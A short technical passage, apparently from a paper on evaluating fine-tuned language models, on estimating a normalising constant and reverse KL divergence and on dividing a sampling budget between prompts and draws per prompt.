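For a report, it helps that Z_c depends only on the base model and the filter or reward. One can estimate it once with many draws, store it and use it for every fine-tuned model. The remaining question is how to divide a budget of B draws between prompts. With M draws per prompt, log Ẑ_c has a bias of about −χ²/(2M), where χ² is the typical chi-squared divergence between a prompt's target and the proposal. If the true distance varies between prompts with variance V, the average over B/M prompts has a variance of about V · M/B. The sum of the squared bias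 and this variance is smallest at

M = [B · (χ²)²/(2V)]^(1/3)

With 320,000 draws in total and V = 1, the example base model's chi-squared divergence of 9 gives about 235 draws on each of 1,360 prompts. The fine-tuned model's divergence of 249 gives about 2,150 draws on each of 150 prompts. Both are far more than the 64 or fewer draws per prompt that are common in training.

If two models answer the same prompts, each log Z_c cancels from the difference between their reverse KLs, and one answer per prompt from each model gives an unbiased estimate of that difference. It is then better to sample more prompts than more answers per prompt.
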